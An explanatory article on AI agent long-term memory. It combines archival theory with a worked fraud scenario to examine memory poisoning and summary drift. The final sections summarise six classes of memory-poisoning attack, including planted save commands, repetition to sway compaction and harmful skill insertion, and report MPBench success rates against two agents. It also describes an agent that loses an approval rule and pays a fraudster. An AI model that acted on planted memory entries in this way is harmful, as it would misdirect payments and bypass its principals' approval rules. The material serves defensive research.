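# Keeping an AI agent's long-term memory trustworthy against poisoning and summary drift

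## What agent memory is and how it goes wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and uses tools such as web search, email or a payment system. The model's parameters stay fixed after training, so nothing the agent reads while working changes them. At each step the model has only its context window, the text it can read at one time. For the agent to know on Tuesday what a user told it on Monday, a program has to store that information outside the window and put it back when it is needed. Information stored outside the window and available in later sessions is the agent's long-term memory.

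Such a memory lets an agent pick up a project where it left off, but it also lets an error last for months. An outsider may get a false entry into the store, which is called memory poisoning. The agent may also lose and distort what people told it by summarising it repeatedly, which is called summary drift.

Suppose a company lets an agent handle its purchasing. On day 1, the manager tells it to ask before making any payment above 500 euros. On day 3, the agent reads a fraudulent email that claims to come from a supplier and gives a new bank account. On day 40, the agent has to pay a 1,800-euro invoice from that supplier. The manager's instruction and the email are no longer in its context window, so whether it asks first and which account it pays depend on what is stored in its memory.

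### Why a larger context window does not solve the problem

Context windows have grown a great deal, but Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mem0*, a paper on the memory system of that name, that a larger window only delays the point at which an agent can no longer reread its whole history. A working relationship of weeks or months eventually outgrows any window. Conversations also change topic. If a user mentions being vegetarian, talks about programming for hours and then asks for a dinner suggestion, the one relevant line is among thousands of irrelevant ones.

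That second problem arises even when the whole history fits in the context window. Du's (2026) survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, points out that models recall material from the middle of a long context less reliably than material near its beginning or end. Anthropic's *Compaction*, a page in its developer documentation for Claude, also gives loss of focus as a reason to shorten long histories, apart from any limit on length. The need to shorten histories is greatest in long jobs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, name coding, research and computer use as settings where the material an agent gathers soon exceeds any fixed window.

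Agent memory resembles document search, but the agent writes to the collection as well as reading from it. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches passages from a static set of documents to help with a single answer. An agent's memory can contain anything the agent has read, whereas a company's document collection contains what its staff put there.

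### Writing, recalling and using an entry

A memory affects nothing until the agent has written it, a later session has recalled it, and the agent has used it in deciding what to do. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning attacks, puts the writing and recalling into symbols. Let $\tau_t$ stand for everything that happens in session $t$: the user's request $x_t$, the agent's actions, what the tools return, and the final reply. When the session ends, the system updates the store:

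$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

Before a session begins, the system looks in the store for whatever bears on the new request:

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The recalled text $c_t$ then goes into the context window along with the request. If the sessions are numbered by day, the fraudulent email is a tool result inside $\tau_3$. If $U$ turns it into an entry, that entry is in $M_3$ and is still in $M_{39}$ unless something removes it. On day 40 the request $x_{40}$ concerns the supplier, so $\rho$ retrieves entries about the supplier, and $c_{40}$ includes the false account number.

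In a well-designed system, according to Du, $U$ summarises, removes duplicates, ranks entries, settles contradictions and sometimes deletes entries, which is why Du describes the cycle as write, manage and read. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the same stages formation, evolution and retrieval. Some systems control these stages with fixed rules, such as summarising after a set number of turns. In others the model chooses when to call memory tools, and a few developers train the model specifically to manage its store. In all of these systems, memory influences the agent's actions, which then influence what it writes next, so one bad entry can affect many later ones.

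An agent may recall a false entry without acting on it. For example, it may read the false account number and still check it against the invoice. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as complete only if the malicious content persists in memory, comes back in a later task, influences the agent and produces a harm specified in advance. The first three conditions can each be measured as a rate. The write rate is how often the agent stores a planted entry, the recall rate is how often a later session retrieves it, and the use rate is how often the retrieved entry changes the agent's behaviour. If each rate counts only the cases that passed the step before, multiplying the three gives the share of attempts that end in changed behaviour.

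### Three basic designs

Summarised notes are text that the model writes and rewrites to represent its history. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes how Claude Code, the company's programming agent, keeps such notes in a folder of plain text files for each project. As the agent works, it writes down whatever it judges would be useful in a future conversation, such as a build command, a lesson from debugging or a user's preference. An index file named MEMORY.md loads at the start of every session, up to its first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first. The agent moves longer notes into separate files and opens them when needed. Users can read, edit or delete any of these notes, and they can also write standing instructions in a file named CLAUDE.md.

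The model treats both kinds of file as context and tries to follow them, but it may not always do so. For blocking an action regardless of what the model decides, Anthropic tells users to write a hook, a script that runs automatically at a fixed point in the agent's work. A 500-euro rule in a notes file is therefore only a reminder. If the agent overlooks it, the payment system will still accept the transfer.

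A retrieval store is a searchable collection of entries from which the system recalls a few for each task. In Mem0, the entries are extracted facts. In the version Chhikara and colleagues described, a model read each new exchange along with a running summary and some recent messages, and picked out short facts worth keeping. The system converted each fact into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and searched by closeness. It also compared each new fact with the ten most similar old ones, and the model chose whether to add the new fact, update or delete an old one, or do nothing.

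Mem0 has since abandoned that further step. Its *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that overwriting sometimes erased key information from the original fact. Mem0's current system only adds facts. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, both facts stay in the store, and the search is supposed to rank the current one higher.

Other retrieval stores record connections between entries. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A-MEM*, built a store of linked notes. Each note holds the original content and its time, plus keywords, tags and a description that a model writes. When a new note arrives, the system finds the most similar existing notes, and the model decides which ones to link to it. The model may also rewrite the descriptions, keywords and tags of those existing notes to reflect the new one, so an email on day 3 can change the description in the agent's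 note from day 1. Zep, another memory product, uses a graph whose points are people and things and whose lines are the facts that connect them. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes Zep's three layers: raw messages at the bottom, extracted facts and the periods for which they hold in the middle, and summaries of related clusters on top.

A raw log is an append-only record of messages, tool calls and tool results as they occurred. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes one such log in a hosted service for long-running agents. A program called the harness calls the model, passes on its tool requests and writes every event to the log. The agent can read back any stretch of the log by position, such as the events just before a particular action. The harness may trim or rearrange what it fetches before passing it to the model, but the log keeps the original. With such a log, an agent that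 looked on day 40 would find the manager's exact words from day 1. It would also find the fraudulent email, because the log records everything that arrives.

An append-only store can consist entirely of derived memories, which are memories that a model produced from earlier material. Mem0, for example, now adds entries without overwriting old ones, but every entry is derived. If the model misread the original message, the misreading stays in the store permanently.

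Du calls hybrid stores, which mix these designs, the norm in production. Zep's layers combine raw messages with facts and summaries. *MemMachine* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) stores whole conversation turns with their speaker, time and session, and splits them into sentences for searching. A match on one sentence returns the whole turn, plus the turn before and the two after. The system also keeps a summary of recent conversation and a profile of the user's preferences. With several layers, it matters a great deal which one the agent reads first, and whether it goes back to the original words when a payment depends on them.

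### How summarising loses a rule

Compaction replaces a long working history with a short summary when the context window fills. In Anthropic's version, this happens by default when the input passes 150,000 tokens (word fragments). The model writes a summary, the service drops everything before it, and work continues from the summary. The default prompt instructs the model to record anything helpful to the task, including the current state, next steps and lessons learned. It does not mention standing instructions from the user, though a developer can replace the prompt. Although compaction happens in the middle of a job, it also affects long-term memory, because the agent can base later notes only on the summary unless someone has stored the original messages elsewhere.

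Consolidation merges or rewrites existing entries into more general ones. Du gives the example of a user who corrects a date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February. Consolidation replaces the three entries with one recording that the user prefers day before month. The new entry is shorter and more useful, but it no longer shows that the preference was inferred from three corrections.

Each pass of either operation discards something, and the next pass has only the remainder to work from. Summary drift is the growing loss and distortion that results. Rare but important details are the most likely to be lost. Du imagines a user telling an agent on day one never to call the production database directly. The instruction survives the first round of summarising but is gone by the third. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) explains why rules about conduct are especially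 easy to lose. The user states the rule once, and it stays in the agent's context only if every later summary keeps it. An agent that forgets what a web page should contain can look at the page it has built so far, but nothing in its work would show that it was told to ask permission.

Drift could erase an instruction to the purchasing assistant over a few weeks. On day 1 the manager says "ask before any payment above 500 euros". The summary at the end of the first week reads "the manager wants to approve larger payments", and two weeks later it has become "the manager is careful about spending". The last version describes the manager fairly but is useless as an instruction, because it omits both the figure and the duty to ask. The agent is unlikely to notice. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) observes that a model that has lost a constraint in this way falls back on a reasonable default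 without reporting any uncertainty. Here, the default would be to pay an invoice when it falls due.

### How poisoning differs from prompt injection

Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store false or harmful content that influences later sessions. Agents that handle email and documents are vulnerable because, as *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes, they routinely read these untrusted sources. On day 3 the assistant reads the fraudulent message and stores a line giving a new account number for the supplier. The line contains no command and looks like the other supplier details the assistant is meant to store.

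Ordinary prompt injection is an older attack in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will read, hoping the model will follow them. An email might include an instruction to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. The attack works only while the planted text is in the context window. Memory poisoning can start with the same email, which may even tell the agent to save something, but it leaves an entry in memory that remains after the session ends.

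Defenders therefore have to check the agent's memory as well as incoming requests. In the attack that Chen and colleagues model, the later request comes from a normal user and contains no hostile text, and the user sees no sign that anything is wrong. A filter that inspects the request on day 40 will find an ordinary instruction to pay an invoice, because the false account number comes from the agent's own store. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) identifies the weakness in that store as systems retrieving entries across sessions without verifying where they came from.

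Poisoning and lossy summarising can also combine. Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who puts a payment instruction into a supplier's onboarding document and marks it as valid only until 30 June. The agent reads the document in May and stores the payment details without the expiry date. In July it recalls what looks like a standing rule and sends a payment to an obsolete account.

### Day 40

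On the due date, the purchasing assistant can be in one of four states, depending on whether its memory still contains the approval rule and which account number it recalls.

| | Recalls the true account | Recalls the false account |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule kept** | Asks the manager, then pays the supplier | Asks the manager, who may or may not spot the change |
| **Rule lost** | Pays the supplier without asking | Pays the fraudster without asking |

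If the rule has survived but the account number is false, the outcome depends on what the agent shows the manager. A manager who is asked only to approve 1,800 euros for a familiar supplier has no reason to check the account number. If the request adds that the number changed on day 3 because of one email, the manager has good reason to phone and check. The agent can add that detail only if its memory recorded where the number came from.

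## What archivists require of a trustworthy record

A manager approving a payment on day 40 relies on documents about events that nobody can observe again. Archivists worked on this problem long before computers existed. Archival science is the study of how people and organisations make, keep and select records. Much of its current theory of trust comes from Luciana Duranti of the University of British Columbia and from InterPARES, the international research project on trustworthy digital records that she leads.

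Archivists have said little about the memories of AI agents. *AI in Archival Science* (Shinde, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) reviews 45 papers, selected because they apply AI to archives, for example to read handwriting or sort email. Riter, Mehra and colleagues (2025), in *Representation and Authenticity in AI Generated, Curated, and Mediated Archives*, report that scholars have begun to study the evidential properties of archives that AI generates. ISO (2026), the international standards body, registered a project in March for a specification on records management and AI, which is still in development. The closest parallel in computing is a survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), which treats each memory item as evidence and argues that its origin, updates, retrievals and later influence should remain open to inspection. Archivists wrote their requirements for offices staffed by people,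 so applying them to the purchasing assistant is an inference from their theory.

### Records as by-products of work

MacNeil's *Providing Grounds for Trust* (2000) gives the definition of a record that InterPARES uses. A record is a document that a person or organisation makes or receives in the course of practical activity, as an instrument and by-product of that activity, and sets aside for action or reference. An invoice is a record because the supplier issues it to be paid.

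Archivists care that a record is a by-product of other work because this gives them a reason to trust it. Someone who fills in a delivery slip is trying to get goods delivered and has little motive to slant the slip for a reader years later. Duranti's lecture slides, *The Reliability, Accuracy and Authenticity of Digital Records* (2007), list this naturalness and impartiality among the characteristics an archivist must keep intact.

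That reasoning applies fairly well to a raw log, since the program around the model records a tool call because the call happened. It applies badly to the agent's notes, because an agent writes a note so that a later session will read it and act on it. The note still counts as a record, because it is an instrument of the purchasing work, but it lacks the impartiality that archivists expect of a by-product. The fraudulent email also lacks impartiality, since its writer wanted to change a later payment. An attacker who knows that agents keep notes can word an email to influence what the agent writes in them.

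A record must also stay the same. InterPARES's *Principles and Criteria* requires a record to have a fixed form, stable content, links to other records and an identifiable context. Duranti observed in 2007 that most systems that should contain records do not, because the material in them lacks a fixed form and stable content. A memory system that rewrites old notes whenever new ones arrive has the same defect, unless it keeps every version.

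### Reliability, accuracy and authenticity

Duranti, in *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995), calls a record reliable when a reader can treat it as the fact for which it is evidence. A reliable certificate of citizenship, for example, can stand in for the fact that its holder is a citizen. Reliability depends only on how complete the record's form is and how tightly a procedure controlled its creation. The most common elements of form are a date and a signature. The date relates the writer to the information, and the signature makes a particular person responsible for it. The procedure determines who is competent to sign, and it may require two people to record the same fact separately.

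Duranti compares two memos from a manager to an employee. One carries the manager's signature and goes through the records office. The other goes straight to the employee's email address with no control. Both are originals, but the employee can safely act on the signed memo and should verify the emailed one. An unsolicited email about a new bank account resembles the emailed memo.

The person who makes a record should also be competent to make it and have a duty or a direct interest in getting it right. The purchasing assistant is competent to record that an email arrived on day 3. It has no independent knowledge of the supplier's bank account, so a note that gives the account number as a plain fact goes beyond what the assistant could know.

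Duranti (2025) points out in *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives* that under existing frameworks an AI system is not the author responsible for the actions in a record, because the law does not recognise it as a person. A note signed "purchasing assistant" therefore assigns responsibility to nobody. To meet the archival requirement for a responsible author, the company would have to name a person or department responsible for what the agent writes.

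A record is accurate when its content is correct and precise. In Duranti's 2007 account, accuracy depends on the author's competence and on controls over how people record and transmit the content. If the agent swaps two digits while copying an account number from an email, its note is inaccurate even if the email was genuine.

An authentic record is what it purports to be and is free from tampering and corruption. InterPARES's *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) divides authenticity into identity and integrity. Identity covers the attributes that distinguish a record from all others: the people involved, the dates it was made, sent, received and filed, the matter it concerns, its attachments and its links to related records.

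InterPARES distinguishes the people behind a record more finely than most software does. The author is the person in whose name the record is issued, the writer is the person who words it, and the originator is the person whose address it is sent from. In the fraudulent email, the apparent author is the supplier, but the address belongs to somebody else. A system that records both the author and the originator can compare them, but this won't expose the fraud if the thief has taken over the supplier's real mailbox.

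A record has integrity if it is complete and uncorrupted in its essential respects, even if some of its bits have changed. The message it must communicate to achieve its purpose has to be unaltered. For most emails, it is enough to preserve the text, author, recipients and date, but a map must also keep its colours.

The same test helps judge a summary. The purpose of the manager's day-1 instruction is to stop any payment above 500 euros until the manager approves it. A summary can safely drop the greeting and small talk. But "The manager wants to approve larger payments" fails the test, because an agent reading it cannot tell whether 1,800 euros counts as larger.

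### Provenance, original order and custody

Archivists group records by origin rather than subject. Under the principle of provenance, they keep together all the records that one person or organisation made or received in the course of its activities. They call such a body of records a fonds, and the rule against mixing it with anyone else's records is *respect des fonds*. Within a fonds, the principle of original order requires archivists to keep the creator's arrangement of the files. Writers on software usually use "provenance" more narrowly, to mean the documented history of a single item.

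Archivists follow these rules because a record often makes sense only alongside the records around it. InterPARES calls the link between records of the same activity the archival bond, and a file number is a common way to express it. In its case studies, the project found many systems that did not capture the bond.

In the purchasing assistant's case, anyone reading the company's correspondence in order can see that the account number changed after one email and that nobody phoned the supplier before or after. No single entry shows this. A search for similar entries returns the number with the supplier's address and delivery terms, which don't reveal that the phone call is missing.

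However, *respect des fonds* does not separate trusted from untrusted material. A fonds includes whatever its creator received, so the manager's instruction and the fraudster's email both belong to the company's fonds. Telling them apart requires the identity attributes, so a builder who only keeps records together by origin would leave the agent exposed. Each entry also needs its author and sender, which software can record in an origin label.

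Custody concerns what happens to a record after its creation. If responsible keepers have held it without a gap, and nobody else could change it, a reader has grounds to presume that it is intact. InterPARES asks the organisation to define who may create, modify, annotate, move or destroy records, and to monitor this through an audit trail. The keeper should be a trusted custodian with no stake in the content and no reason to alter it. An agent that rewrites its own notes between payments creates, uses and keeps the same records. Even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone, it has a reason to alter them when it wants to shorten the file.

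Archivists and courts traditionally presumed that records were authentic if an organisation relied on them in its ordinary business. InterPARES no longer accepts this as sufficient for electronic records and also asks for evidence that nobody has altered them inappropriately. Agent memory needs this extra evidence because, if reliance alone counted, a false account number would seem more authentic each time the agent used it to pay an invoice.

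### Why only the ability to reproduce a digital record can survive

A signed letter in a folder is the same physical object that its author signed. A computer stores only a string of bits, which software must turn into a readable document each time someone opens it. MacNeil quotes Ken Thibodeau, who chaired InterPARES's preservation task force, as concluding that, strictly speaking, an archive cannot preserve an electronic record, only the ability to reproduce it.

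Archivists used to rely on ink, paper and seals, which can reveal a forgery, but an altered digit in a text file looks like any other digit. Duranti (2006) writes in *The Future of Our Memory* that readers can no longer verify authenticity from the record itself and must infer it from information outside the record. That information includes audit trails, copies held elsewhere and registers of incoming mail.

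InterPARES's *Research Questions and Findings of the Preservation Task Force* extends the chain of custody to storage and retrieval, because both transform the record. The day-3 email goes through several such steps between the mail tool and the context window on day 40, so a secure notes folder protects it during only some of them.

Duranti's 2007 slides distinguish the stored record from the manifested record, which is what a person or system is shown. Producing the manifested record requires the stored content and the rules for selecting and arranging it. In an agent, the raw log supplies the content and the program around the model supplies the rules. To reconstruct exactly what the model was shown on day 3, an investigator needs both the log and the version of the rules running that day.

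Those slides also allow the form of a record to vary within limits, as long as fixed rules govern the variation and the same query always gives the same result. A memory system that asks a model to write a new summary at every recall will usually not meet this condition, since the wording can differ each time. To meet it, the system would have to store each summary an agent acts on.

InterPARES also requires the keeper to record who made a copy and when, how it relates to its source, and how copying affected its form and content. If the keeper knows that a copy does not fully reproduce the record, users must have ready access to that information. A summary could meet a similar requirement by including its date, the model that wrote it, the messages it covers, and a warning that it omits amounts. The summaries of the purchasing assistant's first weeks do not include this warning.

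### The email and the note

Records managers have their own international standard, ISO 15489, which Standards Australia's *AS ISO 15489.1:2017* (2017) adopts. The standard lists authenticity, reliability, integrity and useability as the characteristics of authoritative records. Useability adds to the requirements described so far. According to BSI's *BS ISO 15489-1:2016* (2016), evidence should be accessible "to those who need it, for as long as it is required".

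The table turns each requirement into a question about a memory entry. It assumes that the company's mail server still holds the fraudulent email and that the agent's note contains only the words "Supplier bank account" and the new number.

| Requirement | Question | Day-3 email | Agent's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By-product of work** | Did it arise from the work, without any aim of influencing a later reader? | No. The fraudster wrote it to redirect a payment | No. The agent wrote it for later sessions to use |
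| **Stable content** | Has it stayed the same since then? | Yes | Only until the agent next tidies its notes |
| **Reliability** | Was its maker in a position to know the fact, and did a procedure control its making? | No, on both counts | No. The agent had only the email, and no procedure required a check |
| **Accuracy** | Is the content correct and precise? | Precise but false | An exact copy of a false number |
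| **Identity** | Who wrote it, who sent it, when and about what? | The address and time are on record, but the named author is false | The matter is clear, but the author, date and source are missing |
| **Integrity** | Is the message complete and unaltered? | Yes | No. The number survives without the fact that an email supplied it |
| **Provenance** | Whose activity does it belong to, and is it still with the related records? | The company's purchasing, in its mailbox | The company's purchasing, but apart from the email |
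| **Original order** | Can a reader see what came before and after? | Yes | No |
| **Custody** | Who has held it, and who could have changed it? | The mail provider and administrators | The agent and anyone with access to its folder |
| **Reproduction** | Can the system show it again as it first appeared, and document any changes? | Yes, with working mail software | It can show the current text, but not earlier versions |
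| **Useability** | Can whoever needs it find and understand it in time? | Yes, but only by searching the mailbox | Yes. It appears when the agent looks up the supplier |

The note compares well with the email only on useability, which largely determines what the agent reads on day 40. The email does much better on the rows about keeping and handling, but it fails on reliability, so consulting the original email would not be enough to protect the company.

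Adding "from an email received on day 3, sender not verified" to the note would improve its identity, integrity and link to the original. The account number would still be unreliable until somebody phoned the supplier on a known number and recorded the answer.

That record could then be better evidence than the email, even though it came later. Duranti describes a Roman precedent in which municipal officials transcribed private agreements into public registers. These copies were sometimes more reliable than the originals because the copying followed a public procedure. A derived memory can likewise be more reliable than its source if the process of creating it includes a check that the source lacked, but a model paraphrasing an email performs no such check.

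### The three designs, requirement by requirement

The next table applies the same requirements to summarised notes, retrieval stores and raw logs. The comparison is based only on what each design's structure makes possible, and on the assumption that the agent cannot edit the raw log. Measuring how the designs perform under attack would take experiments.

| Requirement | Summarised notes | Retrieval store | Raw log |
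|---|---|---|---|
| **By-product of work** | No. The model writes for later use | Original passages qualify, extracted facts do not | Yes, for events written down as they occur |
| **Stable content** | No. The model rewrites the text | Yes if the store only adds entries, otherwise no | Yes |
| **Reliability** | The design adds no check on the facts | The design adds no check on the facts | The design adds no check on the facts |
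| **Accuracy** | Every rewrite can introduce errors | Extraction can introduce errors, but original passages stay exact | Exact wording, including any false statements |
| **Identity** | Only what the model chooses to mention | Good if each entry has fields for source and date | Good. Each event has a type, a time and a position |
| **Integrity** | Weak | Good for passages, weak for facts without a link to their source | Good |
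| **Provenance** | Sources merge in one text | Sources mix unless entries carry labels | One agent's activity stays together |
| **Original order** | Usually lost | Lost in search results, recoverable from dates | Kept |
| **Custody** | The agent is both writer and keeper | Varies. In many stores the model can update entries | A separate program writes, and the agent only reads |
| **Reproduction** | Current version only | The entry, but often not the conversation behind it | The events, plus what the model saw if the display rules survive |
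| **Useability** | High while the notes are short | High when the search finds the right entry | Low without an index or search tool |

Retrieval stores vary the most. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) found that stores of flat text obscure where recalled content came from, what role it played and how much factual authority it has. An entry need not be flat text, however. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) pairs each item $x$ with a provenance record:

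$$\pi(x) = \langle o(x),\, t(x),\, \mathrm{ev}(x) \rangle$$

Here $o(x)$ is the item's origin, such as a document, a dialogue or an inference. Its creation time $t(x)$ cannot change, and $\mathrm{ev}(x)$ is a pointer that leads back to the raw material, possibly through intermediate summaries. In archival terms, the origin and creation time supply part of the item's identity, and the pointer works like an archival bond. If the purchasing assistant's note had this structure, the manager could follow the pointer from the account number to the email.

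InterPARES also requires an organisation that holds several copies of a record to have a procedure for identifying the authoritative one. A hybrid store needs such a procedure because its summary and log can disagree. For example, the summary may give the manager's rule as "approve larger payments" while the log contains "500 euros". Unless the designer specifies that the log prevails, the agent will probably follow whichever version it reads first.

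The raw log does best overall, but it is seriously weak on useability, because a rule cannot affect a payment if the agent never finds it among forty days of tool results. Archivists also choose which documents to keep and which to destroy, a task they call appraisal, rather than keeping everything forever.

### Authentic records with false content

Suppose a dishonest clerk at the real supplier sends the day-3 email from the supplier's own address but gives the clerk's private account number. The supplier's name, the address and the date are all correct, and nobody has altered the text. The email passes every test of identity and integrity, even though any payment to that account would go to the clerk.

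Archivists accept that proving a record's authenticity does not make it more reliable than it was at its creation, a point Duranti made in 1995. If nobody controlled how an email was made, an electronic seal or time stamp makes it an authentic record, but a reader still cannot treat it as fact. Duranti's closest term to truthfulness is genuineness, which readers may presume only when a record is both reliable and authentic.

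A raw log therefore preserves poisoned messages as faithfully as any others. Its entry for day 3 is good evidence that a message with certain words arrived from a certain address, but poor evidence of the supplier's real bank account. Hash chains, which make later alterations detectable, strengthen the evidence that the message arrived but not the evidence that the account is correct. An agent that treats its log as a list of facts will be wrong about the account for as long as the log exists.

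A summary can be authentic but unreliable. The week-three summary, "the manager is careful about spending", is an authentic record of what the agent wrote at the time, but it is unreliable evidence of the manager's instruction. It would be very useful to an investigator asking why the agent paid without approval, because it was the information the agent had. To find out what the manager had ordered, the investigator should ignore the summary and look for the original message.

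The account note should be read in the same two ways, but its wording encourages only one. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that a claim from outside can reappear as the agent's own experience, and compares this with people who remember a statement but misremember who made it. "An email gave this number" is a true statement about day 3, but "Supplier bank account" followed by the number turns the fraudster's claim into the agent's own.

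Pointers to sources do not fully solve this. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) notes that a memory can combine individually supported facts into a relation they do not justify. For example, an agent may have an email announcing a new account and a genuine invoice from the supplier. It could combine them into "pay this invoice to the new account" and cite both documents correctly, although the invoice never mentioned the new account. The paper also identifies the opposite error, in which a memory's cited sources leave out evidence that supports it. Checking that each cited source exists would miss both errors.

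### Whether records are neutral evidence

Everything so far assumes that a well-kept record reflects an event outside itself, which some archivists dispute. MacNeil, in *Trusting Records in a Postmodern World* (2001), traces the assumption to seventeenth-century ideas about evidence, especially John Locke's, which lawyers and historians adopted and passed on to archivists. In this view, a record is a witness to an event, and a good record-maker is an observer who adds nothing personal. Postmodern critics reply that the people who design forms and procedures decide which events can be recorded, and that these decisions reflect power as well as a concern for truth.

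MacNeil gives the example of a signature, which on the traditional view supports the truth of a document by making someone answerable for it. But a signature can also stop people from asking whether the document is true. A digital signature has this effect even more strongly, because the signer is supposed to be unable to deny it later. A "verified" mark in an agent's memory could have a similar effect. Even if the mark means only that the text is unaltered, an agent or a manager may take it as a reason to skip the phone call that would check whether the text is true.

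In *The Past that Archives Keep* (2001), Brothman objects to the word "evidence" itself, arguing that record-keepers keep records, and that evidence comes into being only later, when someone uses those records to answer a question. Nobody can put the evidence in beforehand, because the question isn't yet known. Duranti, more confidently, holds that good forms and procedures can make a record fit to stand for a fact from the start, and that a neutral custodian can keep it so.

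For agent memory, the dispute applies most directly to the raw log, which is easy to mistake for a complete and neutral account. Somebody chose its format and scope, and it may omit the entries that a search considered and rejected, the part of a long email that a tool cut off, or the conversation in which the manager told a colleague that the supplier had changed banks. A missing entry shows that an event did not happen only if the log would have recorded that event.

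Recent work on auditing agents makes the related point that an unaltered log can still be misleading, though it does not draw on archival theory. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent's log records three emails while an independent mail gateway shows four. The paper argues that if an agent could have taken a forbidden action without changing any independent record, no sound rule for reading those records can establish that it did not. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) credits Zhao and colleagues with the same conclusion, that a log can have integrity without being complete. The purchasing assistant's log could be intact and still omit a payment that the bank's statement would show.

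One response is to document the choices behind a log. In a 2025 lecture, Duranti recommended keeping paradata, meaning information about the procedures and tools that produced a record and the people who used them. For an agent, this would include the model version, the logging settings, the rules for trimming long results and the name of whoever set them. A later reader can use paradata to see which kinds of event the log could have missed, but not to recover the missing events.

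MacNeil still sees a point in having standards. Society wants people who act in its name to be accountable, so it has an interest in agreeing what counts as a reliable and authentic record, even if the agreement is a human construction that later generations will revise. She suggests asking, as pragmatist philosophers do, what we would commit ourselves to by believing a record. For the purchasing assistant, the answer depends on the entry. Believing a note about the manager's preferred date format commits the company to very little, and a mistake is easy to correct. But the account number came from a single email that nobody checked, and believing it commits the company to sending 1,800 euros to a stranger.

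## How false entries get into memory

The fraudulent email of day 3 can do lasting harm only if the purchasing assistant turns part of it into a stored entry. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* identifies four ways agents write to long-term memory, called write channels. They differ in what triggers a write and who decides what the entry contains. The paper considers an outside attacker who can only put text where the agent will read it, such as in an email, a document or a web page. The attacker cannot open the memory store, change the agent's instructions or pose as its user.

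### The four write channels

An agent may write an entry in response to a request in the text it reads, storing the content supplied in the request more or less as given. This is the intended behavior when the manager tells the assistant to remember the 500-euro rule. But a model reads its whole context window as one sequence of text and can't reliably tell instructions from material it is only supposed to read, so a request to remember something can also work from inside an email.

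Many agents also have a standing write policy, a line in the developer's instructions telling the model to save whatever seems relevant or important. Anything the agent reads can then trigger a write, and the model decides what to save. The account number in the day-3 email could easily enter memory this way, without anybody asking the agent to remember it.

In some agents, compaction also writes to long-term memory. It runs when the context window fills or the session ends, and what it saves depends on the compaction prompt and how the model summarises. Compaction prompts typically don't ask the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources, so a stranger's claim and the manager's instruction can end up side by side in one summary. An outsider also has some influence over when compaction runs, since long documents fill the window sooner.

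Finally, an agent may save a procedure, often called a skill, as a set of steps to load for similar tasks. It may do this after finding a new sequence of steps, recovering from an error, accepting a correction or simply completing a task successfully. The agent decides whether to save a skill and what to include. A false skill is more dangerous than a false fact because it directs the agent's actions. Some agents also revise their skills after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as sound. If the purchasing assistant saved its payment to the fraudster as "how to pay this supplier", each later payment would seem to confirm the procedure because the bank would report no error.

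An entry can also become false without an attacker. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes an experiment called PASB, in which a user makes a claim in one session and the researchers test the agent in a new one. The agent sometimes recorded the claim in its notes more confidently than the user had stated it. When the researchers edited those notes, the agent relied on the claim less.

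### Six classes of attack

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* sorts attacks on these channels into six classes. In one, explicit command insertion, the attacker includes text instructing the agent to save something. In another, conditional command insertion, the agent is instructed to do so once the user gives an ordinary reply, such as agreeing to a suggestion, so the user triggers the save without knowing about the condition.

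In salience-driven compaction poisoning, the attacker repeats a claim several times in the material, and the model treats the repetition as a sign of importance when it summarises.

In policy-conformant fact injection, the attacker presents a false statement as ordinary information that the agent is supposed to save. The day-3 email is an example. In false precedent insertion, the attacker invents a record of a successful past task so that the agent will copy its steps. In skill-procedure insertion, the attacker gets a harmful step into a task that the agent is likely to save as a skill.

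The paper calls an attack strong-signal if its text contains patterns a classifier could detect, such as commands, conditions or repetition. A weak-signal attack reads like legitimate content. False facts, false precedents and skill insertion are all weak-signal attacks.

### MPBench

The same paper introduces MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases, with 600 for each class except skill insertion, which has 240. Each case gives an agent a task involving material, such as a file or an email, that contains the attacker's text. After the session, a second model judges whether any stored entry would lead to the behaviour the attacker wanted. If so, the agent gets a related question in a new session, and the judge checks whether the agent's answer or actions reflect the entry. This last measurement combines the recall rate and the use rate, because when an answer is harmless, it doesn't record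 whether the agent never retrieved the entry or retrieved it and ignored it.

The researchers tested OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and HERMES, an agent from Nous Research that writes its own skills. Both ran on GPT-OSS-120B with their default settings. Averaged over the classes, the write rate was 34% on OpenClaw and 67% on HERMES, and stored entries affected later behaviour in 17% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. The "acted on" columns in the table show the share of all attempts that changed behaviour, calculated by multiplying the two published rates for each class.

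| Attack class | Write channel | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: written and acted on | HERMES: written | HERMES: written and acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Explicit command** | Explicit instruction | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| **Conditional command** | Explicit instruction | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| **Repetition before compaction** | Compaction | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
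| **False fact** | Standing policy | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
| **False precedent** | Standing policy | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| **Skill insertion** | Experience to procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 36.0% |

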